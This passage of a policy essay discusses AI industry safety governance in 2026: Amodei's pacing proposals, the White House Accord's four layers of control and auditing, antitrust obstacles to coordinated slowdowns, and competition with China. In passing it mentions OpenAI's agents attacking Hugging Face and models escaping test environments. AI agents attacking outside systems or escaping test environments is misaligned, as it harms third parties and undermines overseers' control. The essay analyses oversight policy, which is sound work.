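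Anyone could verify that the document existed, but rival researchers could not check the tests it described and could punish xAI only by embarrassing it. This may explain why the improvement was limited. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, moved xAI down from fourth place to seventh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI received a failing grade and that the largest companies had weakened key commitments even as their models became more powerful.

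### Amodei's three proposals

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a more ambitious form of common standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. This resembles the nuclear executives' view of Three Mile Island, and Amodei was a competitor who could have used the attack to win customers.

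He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

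Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this commitment. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that development should slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Of the three, only Altman made a specific pledge, and it concerned a safeguard that need not delay a release.

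Evaluators can verify some of what the two companies promise, within the terms of access described earlier. They can punish either company only by publishing criticism or refusing to continue the evaluations.

Amodei thinks that rivals can also improve one another's practices without an agreement, through what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had led them to choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a safety reformer at a rival company can argue that the company is losing researchers because it lacks a safeguard. In the model, *d* would shrink or even turn negative. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits name a safety practice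 because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead the other companies to overestimate its importance.

Anthropic also went further than its September promise. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also now requires a 14-day wait before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary rule requires.

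Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough because one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Google's recent releases may already show how difficult self-regulation is. The company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei. Google had not promised to delay anything, and frequent releases do not prove that it tested the models badly. Still, a reformer at Anthropic who wants a second six-week delay will have to explain why customers would not go to Google in the meantime.

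### The White House Accord

The widest agreement among AI companies so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised four layers of control, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

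- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

These layers could improve a reformer's position at a company that had none of them. An employee who finds a faulty control could tell a team that reports to directors rather than only to the executive in charge of the launch. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which is a first step towards something like INPO.

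Verification is weak, however, because the Accord has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose its own auditor, and two companies could both report that their controls work after examining quite different things. Nobody can impose a penalty under the Accord, which Trump called morally binding. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, objects that companies under such a system share only what they want to. He points out that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about at least one attack by its agents, until outside investigators found it.

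The government has since added some deadlines, which will at least let outsiders see which companies miss them. At a December 3 meeting with officials, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

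The Accord does little about *d*, since none of the four layers sets a minimum testing time or limits when a company can release a model. A reformer can use the Accord to ask for better monitoring, but an executive who refuses to delay a launch can still cite competition as the reason.

### Antitrust law

American competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act forbids unreasonable agreements in restraint of trade, and courts treat an agreement that only limits output as illegal without weighing its benefits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. A court would view companies more favorably if they shared the cost of safety research but each set its own schedule.

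The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, saying that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that competitors could not defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed on release dates might have to defend their agreement with much the same argument.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" because he suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would keep out new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI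 Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with the resulting rules.

The history of the medical schools partly supports this objection, since established doctors benefited when schools closed and people with no say in the standard lost the most. Amodei answers that his proposed law would apply only to frontier companies. This would exempt small developers for now, but a newcomer would have to comply in full once it caught up with the leaders.

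Others who favour cooperation on safety reply that companies can already do much of it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern. A developer could probably warn its rivals in the same way about a method that models use to escape a test environment. The lawyer Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Internal reformers can use these points when colleagues cite legal restrictions on talking to rivals as a reason to keep a danger secret, which is often a poor excuse.

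It is unclear whether the same freedom extends to an agreement about pace. Companies could ask the Justice Department in advance to state in a letter whether it would object to their plan. But in August the department withdrew one such letter, issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter would not stop private lawsuits either, and one new suit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress (The Legal 500, 2026, *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*).

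An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes several ways to organise a joint halt when a model fails a safety test. In one, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who have agreed to pause if any model fails. A shared auditor would make defection easier to detect than separate auditors would, but a court might still strike down the developers' agreement. In another version, the law requires each developer to run the tests and to pause if it finds dangerous capabilities, so the developers would not need an agreement with one another.

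### Foreign developers and President Trump

An American law or agreement would not bind Chinese developers, and customers who want a faster supplier might eventually turn to them. How much this matters depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By these figures, the American companies would still be ahead after a shared delay of six weeks and would lose few customers. Several such delays in a year could use up the lead, and *d* would start to rise again.

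Amodei wants to protect America's lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by making American models harder to steal or copy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also supports talks with China on safety. These aims may conflict, because export controls give the Chinese government a reason to suspect that any slowdown is meant to keep China behind. A joint limit would also need inspectors both countries trusted, and arranging that is much harder than giving METR six desks at Anthropic.

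Trump, whose administration would have to negotiate such a limit, has rejected the idea of slowing down. On September 14 he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Two weeks later he chose self-policing through the Accord. AI companies can still build something like INPO under him, but it would lack a regulator like the one that could close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

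Supporters of coordination reply that companies should start anyway, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. Standards that companies have already tried would give Congress something to work from, much as committee review of medical research, already in use when the Tuskegee scandal broke, did. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would let an official license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict development that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power might stop a company about to do something disastrous, but it would not help a researcher who thinks a test should last six weeks instead of one. Amodei's compulsory waiting period would help that researcher more, because neither the company nor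 its American rivals could use a new model to build its successor for at least 60 days. An executive would have much less to gain by cutting short the study of a model during that time.
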